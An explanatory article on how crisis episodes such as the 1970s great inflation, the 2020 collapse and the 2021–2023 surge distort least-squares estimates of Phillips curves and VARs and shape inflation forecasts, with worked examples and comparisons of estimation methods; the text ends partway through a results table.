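# Crisis episodes in inflation forecasting: long estimation samples, changing Phillips curves and out-of-sample evaluation

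## Phillips curves, inflation forecasts and the data they are fitted to

Inflation is the rate at which the general price level rises. Central banks set interest rates partly on forecasts of inflation a year or two ahead. Many of the forecasting models contain a Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to slack in the economy, expected inflation and supply shocks such as a jump in the oil price. Economists estimate the equation's coefficients from past data, often covering several decades. In the United States, inflation was fairly stable for most of those years but moved sharply in a few episodes. These episodes can affect the estimated coefficients a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the modeller estimates the equation.

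### Measuring inflation, slack and expectations

The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks the prices of what urban households buy. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) covers a wider range of spending, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses it to define its 2 per cent inflation target. Each index has a headline rate, which covers everything, and a core rate, which excludes food and energy because their prices swing so much. The two rates can differ widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) put headline CPI inflation at 9.1 per cent over the year to June 2022 and core at 5.9 per cent, with energy prices up 41.6 per cent. Much academic work uses a third index, the price index for gross domestic product (GDP).

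Slack is how far the economy's use of labour and capacity is below normal; tightness is the opposite. The usual measure is the unemployment gap, which is the unemployment rate minus a "natural rate" at which the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. Forecasters can't observe the natural rate, so they have to estimate it or choose a value. Some prefer the V/U ratio, the number of job vacancies per unemployed person. The RBA's *Australian Economy Digest* (2026), a literature review from Australia's central bank, treats slack as a stand-in for firms' marginal costs (the cost of producing one more unit), which should drive prices. Expected inflation also matters because a firm that fixes its price for the coming year has to guess what its competitors and suppliers will charge.

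### The equation, and the difference between slope and shift

Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, write out the Phillips curve that the Board's staff had in mind on the eve of the pandemic. In slightly simplified notation it is

π(t) = α·π(t−1) + β·(U − U*) + Z + (1 − α)·π* + e(t), with α between 0 and 1.

The left-hand side is core inflation this quarter. The term α·π(t−1) carries over part of last quarter's inflation, because prices take time to adjust. In practice the staff use several past quarters. The larger α is, the longer a shock affects inflation. If α is 0.5, a one-off shock that adds 1 percentage point to inflation this quarter adds 0.5 points next quarter and 0.25 points the quarter after that.

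U − U* is the unemployment gap and β is the slope of the curve. β is negative because unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation. The curve is flat when β is close to zero and steep when it is far from zero. Z contains the supply shocks, which the staff measure as changes in the relative prices of imports and energy. π* is underlying inflation, the rate at which inflation would settle with no slack and no shocks, and the staff tie it to long-run expectations. Because the weights α and 1 − α sum to one, a lasting rise in π* eventually raises actual inflation by the same amount. The error e(t) covers everything else, such as a change in what Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays hospitals.

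Before the pandemic, the staff judged that π* was stable, β was small and most supply shocks mattered little for core inflation. These judgements fit the years since the mid-1990s. But Peneva and colleagues write that the staff did not fully understand why the curve had become so flat or the trend so steady, and so could not easily tell in real time whether either would last.

A numerical example shows how a change in the Phillips curve's slope differs from a shift of the curve. In this example, α = 0.5, β = −0.2, the natural rate is 4 per cent, and last quarter's inflation and underlying inflation are both 2 per cent. With unemployment at 4 per cent and no supply shock, inflation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 per cent. If unemployment falls to 3 per cent, the equation gives inflation of 2.2 per cent. If inflation is actually 3.0 per cent, the slope may be −1.0, or it may still be −0.2 and a supply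 shock of Z = 0.8 has moved the whole curve up.

| Unemployment rate | Original curve | Steeper slope (β = −1.0) | Shifted curve (Z = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

At 3 per cent unemployment the two explanations fit equally well, but they differ greatly at other unemployment rates. One more point of unemployment removes the whole excess on the steeper curve but only 0.2 points of it on the shifted curve, where the rest goes when the shock fades. A rise in underlying inflation from 2 to 3.6 per cent would also shift the curve by exactly 0.8, so a change in expectations can be mistaken for a change in slope. A shift can also be mistaken for a nonlinear Phillips curve, whose slope depends on the state of the economy and is usually steeper when the economy is tight. If a linear curve shifts up while unemployment is low, a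 plain scatterplot of inflation against unemployment will look bent.

Many forecasting studies use an older form of the equation, called accelerationist, which has no anchor. They set α to 1, so π* drops out and inflation starts each quarter from the previous quarter's rate. In the example, a labour market that stays one point too tight then adds 0.2 points to inflation every quarter without limit, whereas in the staff's version inflation levels off at 2.4 per cent. Choosing between the two forms means judging which past decades the future will resemble.

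### Fitting the curve to past data

Calibration means setting a model's parameters from past data, by estimation or by choice. The Board's staff choose π* by judgement. For a parameter such as β the standard method is least squares. Any trial values of α and β give a fitted inflation rate for every quarter in the estimation sample, the stretch of past data to which the modeller fits the equation. Subtract each fitted rate from the actual one, square the difference and add up the squares:

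S(α, β) = Σ [π(t) − α·π(t−1) − β·(U − U*) − Z − (1 − α)·π*]²

The least-squares estimates are the α and β that make S as small as possible. The same procedure sets the two coefficients for Z, one for import prices and one for energy prices. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 4 points adds as much to S as sixteen misses of 1 point. Minimizing S therefore reduces a few large errors, such as those in a crisis, even when this adds many small errors in quiet quarters.

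The estimated parameters also depend on the choice of sample. Peneva and colleagues fit their illustrative model to 1988–2019, a span of 128 quarters with no year of double-digit inflation. A modeller can instead keep every quarter since the 1950s and let the sample grow over time (recursive estimation), or use a moving window of fixed length (rolling estimation). *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson's survey of the field up to 2008, uses a ten-year window for rolling estimation, so by 1990 the window no longer includes the 1970s.

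Forecasters compare models using out-of-sample evaluation, which tests each model on data not used to fit it. They fit the model to data up to some quarter, forecast inflation over the following year, record the error, then move forward one quarter and repeat. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), and its square root is in percentage points of inflation.

### The rivals

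A Phillips curve is worth including in a forecast only if it beats models that ignore slack. The crudest of these models, from Atkeson and Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, is a random walk forecast, which predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They compared it with three groups of Phillips curve forecasts over fifteen years, including the Federal Reserve Board's own, and none was more accurate.

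An autoregression predicts inflation from its own recent values, with weights estimated by least squares. Forecasters have relied on it for decades.

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, proposed the third standard rival, a trend model with stochastic volatility. The last two words mean that the typical size of the shocks can change over time. The model splits inflation into a trend τ and a passing disturbance η:

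π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

A shock η lasts one quarter, while a shock ε changes the trend permanently. The forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. The logarithm of each shock's variance follows its own random walk, so the estimated variances can rise in a turbulent decade and fall in a calm one without anyone specifying when the change occurs. For the GDP price index, the typical trend shock is estimated at about 0.5 percentage points until around 1970, nearly 1.5 points from then through 1983, and less than 0.2 points after 1990. The typical size of η hardly changed.

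That pattern explains why the naive forecast succeeded. The larger the trend shocks, the more weight a forecast should put on the latest quarter rather than spreading it over several. With a constant-variance version of the model and roughly the shock sizes of 1970–1983, the best forecast puts 75 per cent of its weight on the latest quarter and 19 per cent on the one before. With the shock sizes of 1984–2004, the weights on the last four quarters are about 35, 23, 15 and 10 per cent. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule gives each of the last four quarters 25 per cent. This is close to the 1984–2004 weights but far from the earlier ones, so the rule worked well for the period on which they tested it.

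Stock and Watson also ran the simpler models against each other on GDP price inflation four quarters ahead:

| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression: root mean squared error, in points | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Random walk: MSFE relative to the autoregression | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment: MSFE relative to the autoregression | 0.88 | 1.48 |

Everyone's inflation forecasts became much more accurate after 1984, but the Phillips curve stopped improving them. Standard errors on the ratios in the table are as high as 0.20, so the smaller differences mean little.

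*Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) tested 3,968 randomly generated combinations of factors on US core PCE inflation from 1983 to early 2025, a sample that excludes the 1970s. Phillips curves built on a latent variable, one that the modeller infers from other series, reliably beat traditional Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead and had better odds of beating a benchmark that uses inflation alone.

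### US inflation since 1960

A regime is a period over which the same parameters describe inflation. The postwar record has at least three plausible regimes. In the early 1960s, CPI inflation was near 1 per cent. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* dates the next regime from January 1965 to December 1982, with a peak close to 15 per cent in March 1980. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought inflation down with high interest rates, but this led to two recessions and unemployment above 10 per cent before inflation dipped below 5 per cent in the mid-1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012).

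The Great Moderation followed, with decades of low and stable inflation. CPI inflation averaged 3.5 per cent in the late 1980s. From the mid-1990s, core inflation stayed in a narrow range despite large swings in commodity prices and economic activity, even through the deep recession of 2008–2009.

During the pandemic, core PCE inflation rose from 1.4 per cent over the four quarters of 2020 to 4.6 per cent over those of 2021. CPI inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, the highest twelve-month rate since November 1981. PCE inflation then fell by about 4½ points by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose by only half a point, far less than during the Volcker disinflation.

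Inflation has since picked up again. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) reports PCE inflation of 3.8 per cent over the year and core inflation of 3.3 per cent. Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) describes the core figure as a three-year high. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) reports monthly CPI changes during 2026 ranging from 0.87 per cent in March to −0.42 per cent in June. It is too early to tell whether later modellers will count 2026 as a crisis episode.

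### Two different troubles, and two complaints

For fitting a Phillips curve, 2020 and the inflation surge of 2021–2023 are close to opposites, though they are often grouped into one "pandemic period". In the spring of 2020 the extreme values were on the right-hand side of the equation. Unemployment rose far above anything in the postwar record, while core inflation slipped. The fall in inflation was somewhat larger than the Board staff's equation could explain, but small compared with the collapse in activity. Quarters this far from the average have high leverage, meaning that they have a disproportionate effect on the estimated slope, whatever inflation did in them.

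During the surge, the extreme values were in inflation, the variable on the left-hand side of the equation. Unemployment was 4.8 per cent in September 2021 and 3.9 per cent in December, rates with many precedents, while inflation was rising towards a forty-year high. The Board's staff underpredicted inflation until late 2022, producing a run of large errors, nearly all of the same sign. A least-squares fit that includes this period will attribute the excess inflation to some parameter, whether through a steeper β, a larger α or a stronger response to supply shocks, and a single episode gives little basis for choosing among these.

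One complaint about long samples is that crises influence the estimates too much. Stock and Watson observe in their survey that the great inflation and disinflation dominated forecasters' models into the early 1990s, partly because "most of the variation in the data comes from that period". If a Phillips curve is fitted to that variation, the 1970s therefore affect every later forecast, even in calm years. The opposite complaint is that crises influence the estimates too little, because the sample has only a few crisis quarters among a hundred or more quiet ones, or starts too late to include the 1970s. The model then has a flat slope and a fixed trend when the next crisis begins.

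Crises may have too much influence on the estimate of one parameter and too little on another, even within the same model. In Stock and Watson's trend model, the size of the trend shocks differed more than sevenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, so a single value fitted to the whole record would have suited neither decade. A single value for the size of the temporary shocks, by contrast, would have worked fairly well throughout.

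## How much weight crisis quarters carry in an estimate

Least squares gives the same quarter different weights in different parameters. A stripped-down Phillips curve is enough to see this. Let x(t) be tightness, measured as the natural rate minus the unemployment rate, so that both the gap and its effect on inflation are positive in a tight economy. Let y(t) be what remains of inflation once the modeller has subtracted the terms for past inflation, supply shocks and underlying inflation. Then

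y(t) = b·x(t) + e(t)

This is a regression through the origin: when the gap is zero, tightness adds nothing to inflation.

### The weight of a quarter in the slope

Setting the derivative of the sum of squared errors, Σ [y(t) − b·x(t)]², with respect to b to zero gives Σ x(t)·[y(t) − b·x(t)] = 0, and therefore

b = Σ x(t)·y(t) / Σ x(t)²

Any single quarter with a nonzero gap implies a slope of its own, y(t)/x(t). Since x·y equals x² times y/x, the formula can also take this form:

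b = Σ w(t)·[y(t)/x(t)], where w(t) = x(t)² / Σ x(s)²

The estimate is a weighted average of the single-quarter slopes. Each quarter's weight w(t), also called its leverage, is proportional to its squared gap. A quarter with a gap of 4 points has sixteen times the weight of a quarter with a gap of 1 point, and a quarter with no gap has zero weight.

Weighting quarters by the squared gap makes sense if the slope is the same in every quarter and the errors are equally large. Quarters with large gaps then contain more information about b, because an error of half a point is five times an effect of 0.1 points but only a quarter of an effect of 2 points. Both conditions are doubtful in a crisis.

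An average works differently. Mean inflation over n quarters gives each quarter a weight of 1/n, however strange the quarter was.

### A hundred calm quarters and eight from a crisis

Suppose a sample has 100 calm quarters, in which the gap has size 1 and the slope is 0.1, and 8 crisis quarters, in which the gap is 4 and the slope is 0.6. The calm quarters add 100 × 1² = 100 to the sum of squared gaps and the crisis quarters add 8 × 4² = 128. The pooled slope is

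b = (100 × 0.1 + 128 × 0.6) / 228 = 0.38

Crisis quarters make up 7 per cent of the sample but carry 56 per cent of the weight in the slope estimate. The resulting slope overstates the effect of tightness almost fourfold in calm quarters and understates it in the crisis, where it implies 1.5 percentage points of extra inflation instead of the true 2.4.

Now suppose that inflation from all causes is 2 per cent in the 100 calm quarters and 7 per cent in the 8 crisis quarters. Mean inflation is then (100 × 2 + 8 × 7) / 108 = 2.37 per cent. If a modeller uses this mean as underlying inflation, that part of the equation comes almost entirely from the calm quarters, even though the slope comes mostly from the crisis.

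Adding more calm data reduces the crisis quarters' weight only slowly. Their share would fall to 10 per cent only after 1,152 calm quarters, or 288 years. A ten-year rolling window at first increases their share. With 8 crisis quarters and 32 calm ones in the window, the crisis supplies 80 per cent of the weight and the estimated slope is 0.5. Once the last crisis quarter has left the window, the estimate returns to 0.1, even if the economy has not changed.

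Most published equations include an intercept, so a quarter's weight depends on its distance from the sample average. If half the calm quarters in the example are slack and half are tight, including the intercept hardly matters, and the slope is 0.37. If all of them are slightly tight, the data form two clusters and the fitted line joins them. Its slope is (2.4 − 0.1) / (4 − 1) = 0.77, steeper than the true slope in either period.

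The errors may also be larger in a crisis. If they are three times as large, their variance is nine times as large, and a modeller who weights each quarter by the inverse of its error variance divides the crisis's 128 by nine. The crisis then contributes 14.2, or 12 per cent of the total, and the estimated slope is (10 + 14.2 × 0.6) / 114.2, about 0.16. Several methods for estimating through a crisis rely on this kind of down-weighting. It brings the slope close to the calm value. If the slope differs between calm and crisis periods, that helps in the next calm decade but hurts in the next crisis.

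### Large gaps and large misses

Leverage depends only on x. How far a quarter actually moves the slope depends on inflation too. Fit the curve without quarter t, let m(t) be the amount by which y(t) exceeds that curve's prediction, and then add the quarter back. The slope changes by

x(t)·m(t) / Σ x(s)²

where the sum now includes the added quarter. This formula separates the collapse of 2020 from the surge of 2021–2023. Start from the 100 calm quarters alone, with a slope of 0.1, and add one quarter in the style of spring 2020. Unemployment is 10 points above the natural rate, so the curve predicts that slack will take 1 point off inflation, but inflation falls by only 0.2 points. The miss is a modest 0.8 points. Multiplied by a gap of −10 and divided by 200, it lowers the slope by 0.04, to 0.06.

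Adding a quarter like those of late 2021 instead, with an unremarkable gap of 1 and inflation 4 points above the curve, raises the slope by 4/101, again about 0.04, to 0.14. Eight such quarters would raise it to 0.40. If the gap had been zero in all eight, the same misses would have left the slope unchanged. The surge can therefore make a fitted curve much steeper merely because the labour market was somewhat tight while something else was pushing prices up.

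### Persistence, error size and the choice of variables

An autoregression's persistence parameter is also a slope, with last quarter's inflation as the explanatory variable. Writing μ for mean inflation, the least-squares estimate is

α = Σ [π(t−1) − μ]·[π(t) − μ] / Σ [π(t−1) − μ]²

In an estimate of persistence, a quarter's weight grows with the squared distance of inflation from its mean, so the surge has high leverage, although it had little in the estimate of the slope on tightness. Suppose that inflation has a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 point in the calm quarters, and a mean of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points in the crisis. Suppose also that the eight crisis quarters are consecutive, and that within each period one quarter's deviation from the mean does not help predict the next. Persistence is then zero within each period, but the estimate from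 the pooled data is about 0.45, because the run of crisis quarters around 7 per cent makes high inflation look like a good predictor of high inflation in the next quarter.

The error variance gives every quarter the same weight, but it averages squared errors, so quarters with large errors contribute more to it. If a sample has eight crisis quarters with errors of size 3 and a hundred calm quarters with errors of size 1, the crisis quarters add 72 to the sum of squares and the calm quarters add 100. The pooled standard deviation is √(172/108) = 1.26, which makes forecast intervals about 26% too wide in calm quarters and less than half as wide as they should be in a crisis.

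| Parameter | Calm quarters | Crisis quarters | Estimate from all 108 | Crisis share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Mean inflation | 2% | 7% | 2.37% | 7% |
| Standard deviation of errors | 1 | 3 | 1.26 | 42% |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 68% |

Crises also affect which variables a modeller includes, if the choice is based on fit. In the example, the squared errors sum to 172. A variable that halves the errors in the eight crisis quarters, but does not change those in the other hundred, reduces the sum to 118. A variable that cuts every calm-period error by 25 per cent, but does not change the crisis errors, reduces it only to 128. The modeller would therefore choose the first variable, even though it does not improve the fit in 93 per cent of the sample.

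### Euro-area Phillips curves after three pandemic quarters

In *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, Bobeica and Hartwig (2021) modelled euro-area core inflation using its own previous value, slack, expected inflation and import prices. They tried four measures of slack and ten treatments of expectations, with samples starting in 1995 or 1999. They estimated each version on data to the end of 2019, then again with the first three quarters of 2020 added.

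The curve flattened whichever measure of slack was used, and Bobeica and Hartwig put the fall in the slope at around 40 to 50 per cent. Their column with Nickel, *The euro area Phillips curve* (2021), limits that range to "some specifications". In a simplified version with only the output gap (the distance of GDP from its normal level) and lagged inflation, the slope fell from 0.078 to 0.055, or about 30 per cent. The weighting formula implies that, roughly, three quarters in which inflation did not respond to slack would need about 30 per cent of the weight to lower the slope this much, but they made up about 3 per cent of the observations.

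The coefficients on past and expected inflation also tended to rise, and the intercept fell. Most of the slack and expectations variables lost their statistical significance because the error variance was distorted too. The shifts in the coefficients were not statistically significant, but they lowered the inflation forecasts in the versions with GDP or unemployment and raised them in those with the output gap. The average forecast across all the versions barely changed.

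Bobeica and colleagues reasonably thought it too early to conclude that the euro-area Phillips curve had become flatter. Lockdowns cut supply and demand at once, with opposite effects on prices, so inflation could hold up even if its response to slack was unchanged. Estimates of slack for 2020 were also likely to change as better data came in. Core inflation did eventually fall, to 0.2 per cent at the end of 2020, just after the last quarter in the regressions.

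A further test in Bobeica and Hartwig's paper shows that leverage caused the fall in the slope. They replaced the usual normal distribution of errors with a fat-tailed one, which gives less weight to quarters with large misses. The slope in the simplified curve still fell by about a third, from 0.089 to 0.059. The extreme values were all in slack, while inflation was fairly stable, so there were no large misses to down-weight.

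### Systems of several series

Many forecasters use a vector autoregression (VAR), a system of equations in which each of several series depends on the past values of all of them. A crisis can then affect the estimates through more variables, since every series is used as an explanatory variable. The usual summary of a VAR is its impulse responses, the paths that all the series follow after a surprise in one of them.

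Bobeica and Hartwig estimated a seven-variable VAR on euro-area data starting in 1980. Only GDP and the euro area's share of world GDP took unprecedented values in 2020. Even so, including the pandemic quarters made the estimated effect of a GDP surprise longer-lasting on GDP itself and weaker on inflation. A 23-variable version became explosive when the sample ran to the second quarter of 2020, meaning that the effect of a surprise grew over time instead of fading.

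The shocks were larger in US data. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used monthly series from December 1988 to May 2020 and estimated that the shocks of March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times their normal size. Because least squares squares the errors, April's shock counts about as much as 4,900 ordinary months, in a sample of 378. If the coefficients stayed as they were, those three months would quadruple the estimated standard deviation of the errors. But least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors, so such large shocks can change the coefficients too. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary data, the impulse responses exploded.

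In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) estimated an eight-variable US model on monthly data from 1975 to March 2022. One version treated March to August 2020 as ordinary months, and the other gave each of them its own intercept, which removes most of their influence. Although these six months are about 1 per cent of the sample, treating them as ordinary shifted the coefficients on their own previous values for the series that had behaved unusually, namely employment, unemployment, consumption and industrial production. The corresponding coefficient for consumer prices was essentially unchanged, as the formula for persistence implies, because prices were not far from normal in those months. Both versions treated 2021 and early 2022 as ordinary, so comparing them does not test how the inflation surge affected the persistence of inflation.

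Including the six months lowered the coefficients for employment and unemployment but raised the one for industrial production. It also changed the forecasts. In March 2022 the version without special treatment predicted that unemployment would start to rise almost immediately, while the other predicted that it would fall for about eight months first. In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19 (2021)*, adding ten months of pandemic data to a US VAR made the responses generally larger and changed their shape, whereas the response of euro-area inflation had shrunk.

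Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, reports some of the largest changes. In a six-variable quarterly model of the United States, the coefficient of employment on its own previous value was 1.28 with data through the end of 2019 and −0.12 with data through early 2022. Employment had shown momentum in the three decades of earlier data, but it collapsed in the second quarter of 2020 and rebounded strongly in the third, and these quarters had the greatest weight in the estimate. The average correlation between surprises in unemployment and surprises in employment, consumption and output went from −0.37 to −0.91. Hartwig warns that at quarterly frequency later data will not easily dilute such a change.

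### Tuning settings

A VAR with twenty series and four lags has 80 slope coefficients in every equation, too many to estimate freely from a hundred or so quarters. Forecasters therefore shrink the coefficients towards simple values, often zero. They also use past data to choose the tuning setting that controls how strongly to shrink.

In the routine Hartwig examined, the strength of shrinkage for each variable depends on that variable's volatility, calculated from squared errors. Between the end of 2019 and early 2022, the measured volatility of employment rose by a factor of 6.46. The routine squares the volatility, so the restriction on the coefficients for past employment became about 42 times tighter. A volatility measure based on medians hardly changed, because the size of the most extreme quarters doesn't affect a median.

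The tighter setting cut the link from employment to prices before the model had used any data to estimate it. Hartwig found that this kept the twenty-variable model from tracking the rise in inflation in 2021. The cause was entirely in the labour-market and output data, since the measured volatility of consumer prices had risen by only 13 per cent. The same setting helped with employment and output early in the pandemic because it damped the model's overreaction to the collapse.

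Lenza and Primiceri found the opposite. When they treated the pandemic months as ordinary data, the estimated amount of shrinkage fell sharply. The two results are compatible because the procedures set shrinkage differently. Hartwig's routine fixes the overall strength of shrinkage before the pandemic and updates only the volatilities, so a volatile series gets a tighter restriction. Lenza and Primiceri let the overall strength depend on how well the model fits, and only very loosely restricted coefficients could fit the data from spring 2020. A crisis can therefore make a model too rigid or too loose, depending on the procedure.

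Choosing settings by fit does not rule out an absurd model either. In the 23-variable euro-area VAR, stronger shrinkage gave much steadier impulse responses, but the weaker setting, which produced the explosive version, still scored better on the standard criterion for comparing such models. That criterion measures how probable each model makes the observed data.

### Explosive inflation forecasts

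Most of this evidence comes from the collapse of 2020, when inflation moved little. *Inflation Forecasting in Turbulent Times* (Ertl, Fortin and colleagues, 2024) also covers the later surge in inflation. It uses monthly data starting in 2004 for six euro-area countries that relied heavily on Russian gas, including Germany, Italy and Austria. Inflation in these three countries peaked at between 11.6 and 12.6 per cent in late 2022.

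VARs estimated on data up to 2019 predicted that inflation would drop rapidly to its pre-surge rates. VARs with normally distributed errors, estimated on the full data from 2004 to 2023, could produce explosive forecasts, in which inflation moves ever further from its average. Ertl and colleagues call both results implausible and mention them as the motive for their own model. They give no figures, so it is unclear how often the forecasts exploded or in which countries.

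A small change in persistence can turn one failure into the other. In a model with one lag and inflation 8 points above its mean, the excess shrinks to 2.3 points after two years if the monthly persistence parameter is 0.95, but grows to 12.9 points if it is 1.02. Ertl and colleagues also measured inflation over twelve months, so consecutive readings share eleven months of price changes, and persistence is close to 1 even in calm times. During the surge, high inflation was followed by still higher inflation month after month. Those months weigh heavily in the formula for α and each implies a value above 1, while the months of falling inflation imply values below 1. The estimate therefore depends partly on where in the episode the sample ends.

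The inflation surge may not be the only cause. The full sample also includes spring 2020, when extreme swings in output made VARs explosive well before inflation surged.

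## What the forecast failure of 2021 shows about long samples

Models fitted to long samples forecast inflation badly in 2021, although they should have had an advantage if crises dominate the estimates from such samples. Some of these models, including the Federal Reserve Board staff's, used samples that began after the 1970s. Others used samples that included the 1970s and still forecast only about half of the inflation that followed.

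### The Board staff's forecasts

In March 2021 the latest twelve-month core PCE inflation rate was 1.5 per cent. The Board's staff expected a boom, with GDP growth of 6.5 per cent that year and unemployment of 2.7 per cent in 2023. Peneva and colleagues report that the staff therefore raised their inflation forecast to account for supply bottlenecks and for a Phillips curve that might steepen at very low unemployment. Both adjustments were modest, because the economy had rarely been so tight and the historical data suggested only moderate steepening.

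| Staff forecast made in | Core PCE inflation, 2021 | Core PCE inflation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.2 | about 2 |
| July 2021 | 3.1 | |
| October 2021 | 4.0 | |
| January 2022 | | 2.8 |
| March 2022 | | 3.8 |
| Outcome | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The outcome for 2022 is the first official figure, as given in the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025).

The staff had reasons for expecting each rise in inflation to be temporary. In July 2021, vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70 per cent of the recent acceleration in prices. Monthly core inflation then fell from about 0.55 per cent in the spring to 0.25 per cent in the summer, which seemed to confirm the forecast, but it rose again to 0.45 per cent at the end of the year. Even in the staff's pessimistic scenario of March 2021, in which inflation expectations became unanchored, headline PCE inflation was only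 2.4 per cent by the end of 2022, compared with an actual rate of 6 per cent.

Other forecasters made similar errors. *Why Did Almost No One See the Inflation Coming?*, an article in the journal *Intereconomics*, lists forecasts of 2021 core PCE inflation from the first quarter of that year. The lowest, 1.4 per cent, came from a New York Fed model, and the highest, 2.2 per cent, came from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. The Chicago Fed calculated that the average error in the FOMC's forecasts one year ahead rose from 0.28 percentage points before the pandemic to 1.39 points afterwards. For the large banks that trade directly with the New York Fed, it rose from 0.36 to 1.46 points.

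A forecast can fail because the equation is wrong or because its inputs are wrong. To separate the two, Peneva and colleagues took their Phillips curve, fitted to 1988–2019, and ran it forward from the first quarter of 2020 using the actual paths of the unemployment gap, import prices and energy prices. The equation still produced only a small part of the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. Replacing the unemployment gap with the V/U ratio added just 0.15 points in 2021 and 0.45 points in 2022. The staff had underestimated import and energy prices and raised their estimate of the natural rate too slowly, but correcting these mistakes would have helped little.

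The simulation rules out bad inputs as the main cause, but it does not show whether the coefficients were too small or the equation lacked important variables, such as a measure of the chip shortage that held back car production. If the coefficients were too small, the sample may have contributed. Food and energy prices seemed to feed into core inflation in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the effect is hard to find in later data, so a sample that starts in 1988 gives such shocks a small role.

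### A sample that included the 1970s

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, used a sample that goes back to 1960. His model has no slack or supply variables. It forecasts monthly CPI inflation, at an annual rate, from the previous month's inflation and the previous month's error:

π(t) = α + ρ·π(t−1) + e(t) + θ·e(t−1)

A model fitted to data from January 1960 to December 2020 forecast inflation for all twelve months of 2021 without any later data. Its forecasts averaged 3.52 per cent, while actual inflation averaged 6.93 per cent.

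The estimation sample contained the whole of the great inflation, but Stevanović argues that calm months outnumbered it too heavily. Suppose that the sample has T(N) months from a calm regime N and T(C) months from a regime C of supply disruption, in which the intercept α is higher. A modeller who fits a single intercept to all T months gets an estimate that approaches

α = [T(N)/T]·α(N) + [T(C)/T]·α(C)

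This is close to α(N) when regime C is rare. If the economy enters regime C just after the sample ends, the forecast for h months ahead is too low on average:

Bias(h) = E[π(T+h), given regime C from T+1 to T+h] − forecast of π(T+h) > 0

Statistical tests for a break do not help, because they detect changes within the sample, and in December 2020 the change had not yet happened.

The formula treats the intercept as a simple average, which is exact only if the two regimes have the same ρ and θ. As the earlier example with 108 quarters showed, crisis observations have much more weight in an estimate of persistence than in a mean. The estimates here fit that pattern. Persistence, ρ, is 0.86 in the full sample and 0.90 in a sample covering only 1973–1980, so the full-sample estimate was already close to the 1970s value. The intercept differs more, at 0.49 in the full sample and 0.83 in the 1973–1980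 sample.

A forecast a year ahead depends mainly on the long-run rate towards which the model's forecasts converge, α/(1 − ρ). This rate is 3.5 per cent in the full sample and 8.3 per cent for 1973–1980, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two forecasts for 2021. If the forecast starts at 4.4 per cent in January and converges towards 8.3 per cent, it averages about 6.0 per cent over the year with the 1970s persistence and 6.4 per cent with the full-sample persistence.

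The years 1973–1980 make up 96 of the 732 months in the full sample, or 13 per cent. If the long-run rate of 3.5 per cent is an average of 8.3 per cent for those years and a lower rate for the rest, the lower rate is about 2.8 per cent. Including those years therefore raised the forecast by roughly 0.7 points, which moved it a little closer to actual inflation. In January and February 2021, the professional surveys that Stevanović collected put inflation for the year at 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, and the Congressional Budget Office expected 1.9 per cent. The definitions differ somewhat, but a crude model estimated on a long sample came closer than the professionals did.

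### Forecasts that borrow from the 1970s

Stevanović then tried several ways of giving the 1970s more influence. The simplest, which he calls the similarity approach, was to refit the model to data from 1973–1980 alone and start the forecast from December 2020.

An intercept correction leaves a model's coefficients unchanged and adds forecast errors from an earlier episode to its new forecasts. He fitted the model to data up to January 1978, forecast the next twelve months and recorded how far actual inflation was above or below the forecast each month. He then added those twelve errors to the full-sample forecasts for 2021. Because choosing 1978 is somewhat arbitrary, he also made a robust version, which averages the errors over 96 starting dates from 1973 to 1980 and uses a model fitted to earlier data. This correction is smaller because inflation fell during part of the period.

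The fourth method, kernel weighting, gives each month a weight that depends on how closely the growth of the oil price resembled its growth in December 2020. If z is the oil price's annualized monthly growth rate and T is December 2020, the weight of month t is proportional to

exp(−½·[(z(t) − z(T))/b]²)

He sets b = 23.18, so a month whose oil price growth differs by 23 percentage points gets 61 per cent of the maximum weight, and one that differs by 70 points gets about 1 per cent. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 33 months of data.

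For comparison, he included a Markov-switching model, whose coefficients jump between two regimes; a time-varying model, whose coefficients drift; and the average of five machine-learning methods that used about 128 economic and financial series. The last column of the table gives the average absolute monthly forecast error.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Miss for the year | Average monthly miss |
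|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample, 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 3.41 | 3.5 |
| Refitted to 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Intercept correction | 6.83 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Robust intercept correction | 5.00 | 1.93 | 2.6 |
| Kernel weighting | 7.82 | −0.89 | 1.9 |
| Markov-switching | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.8 |
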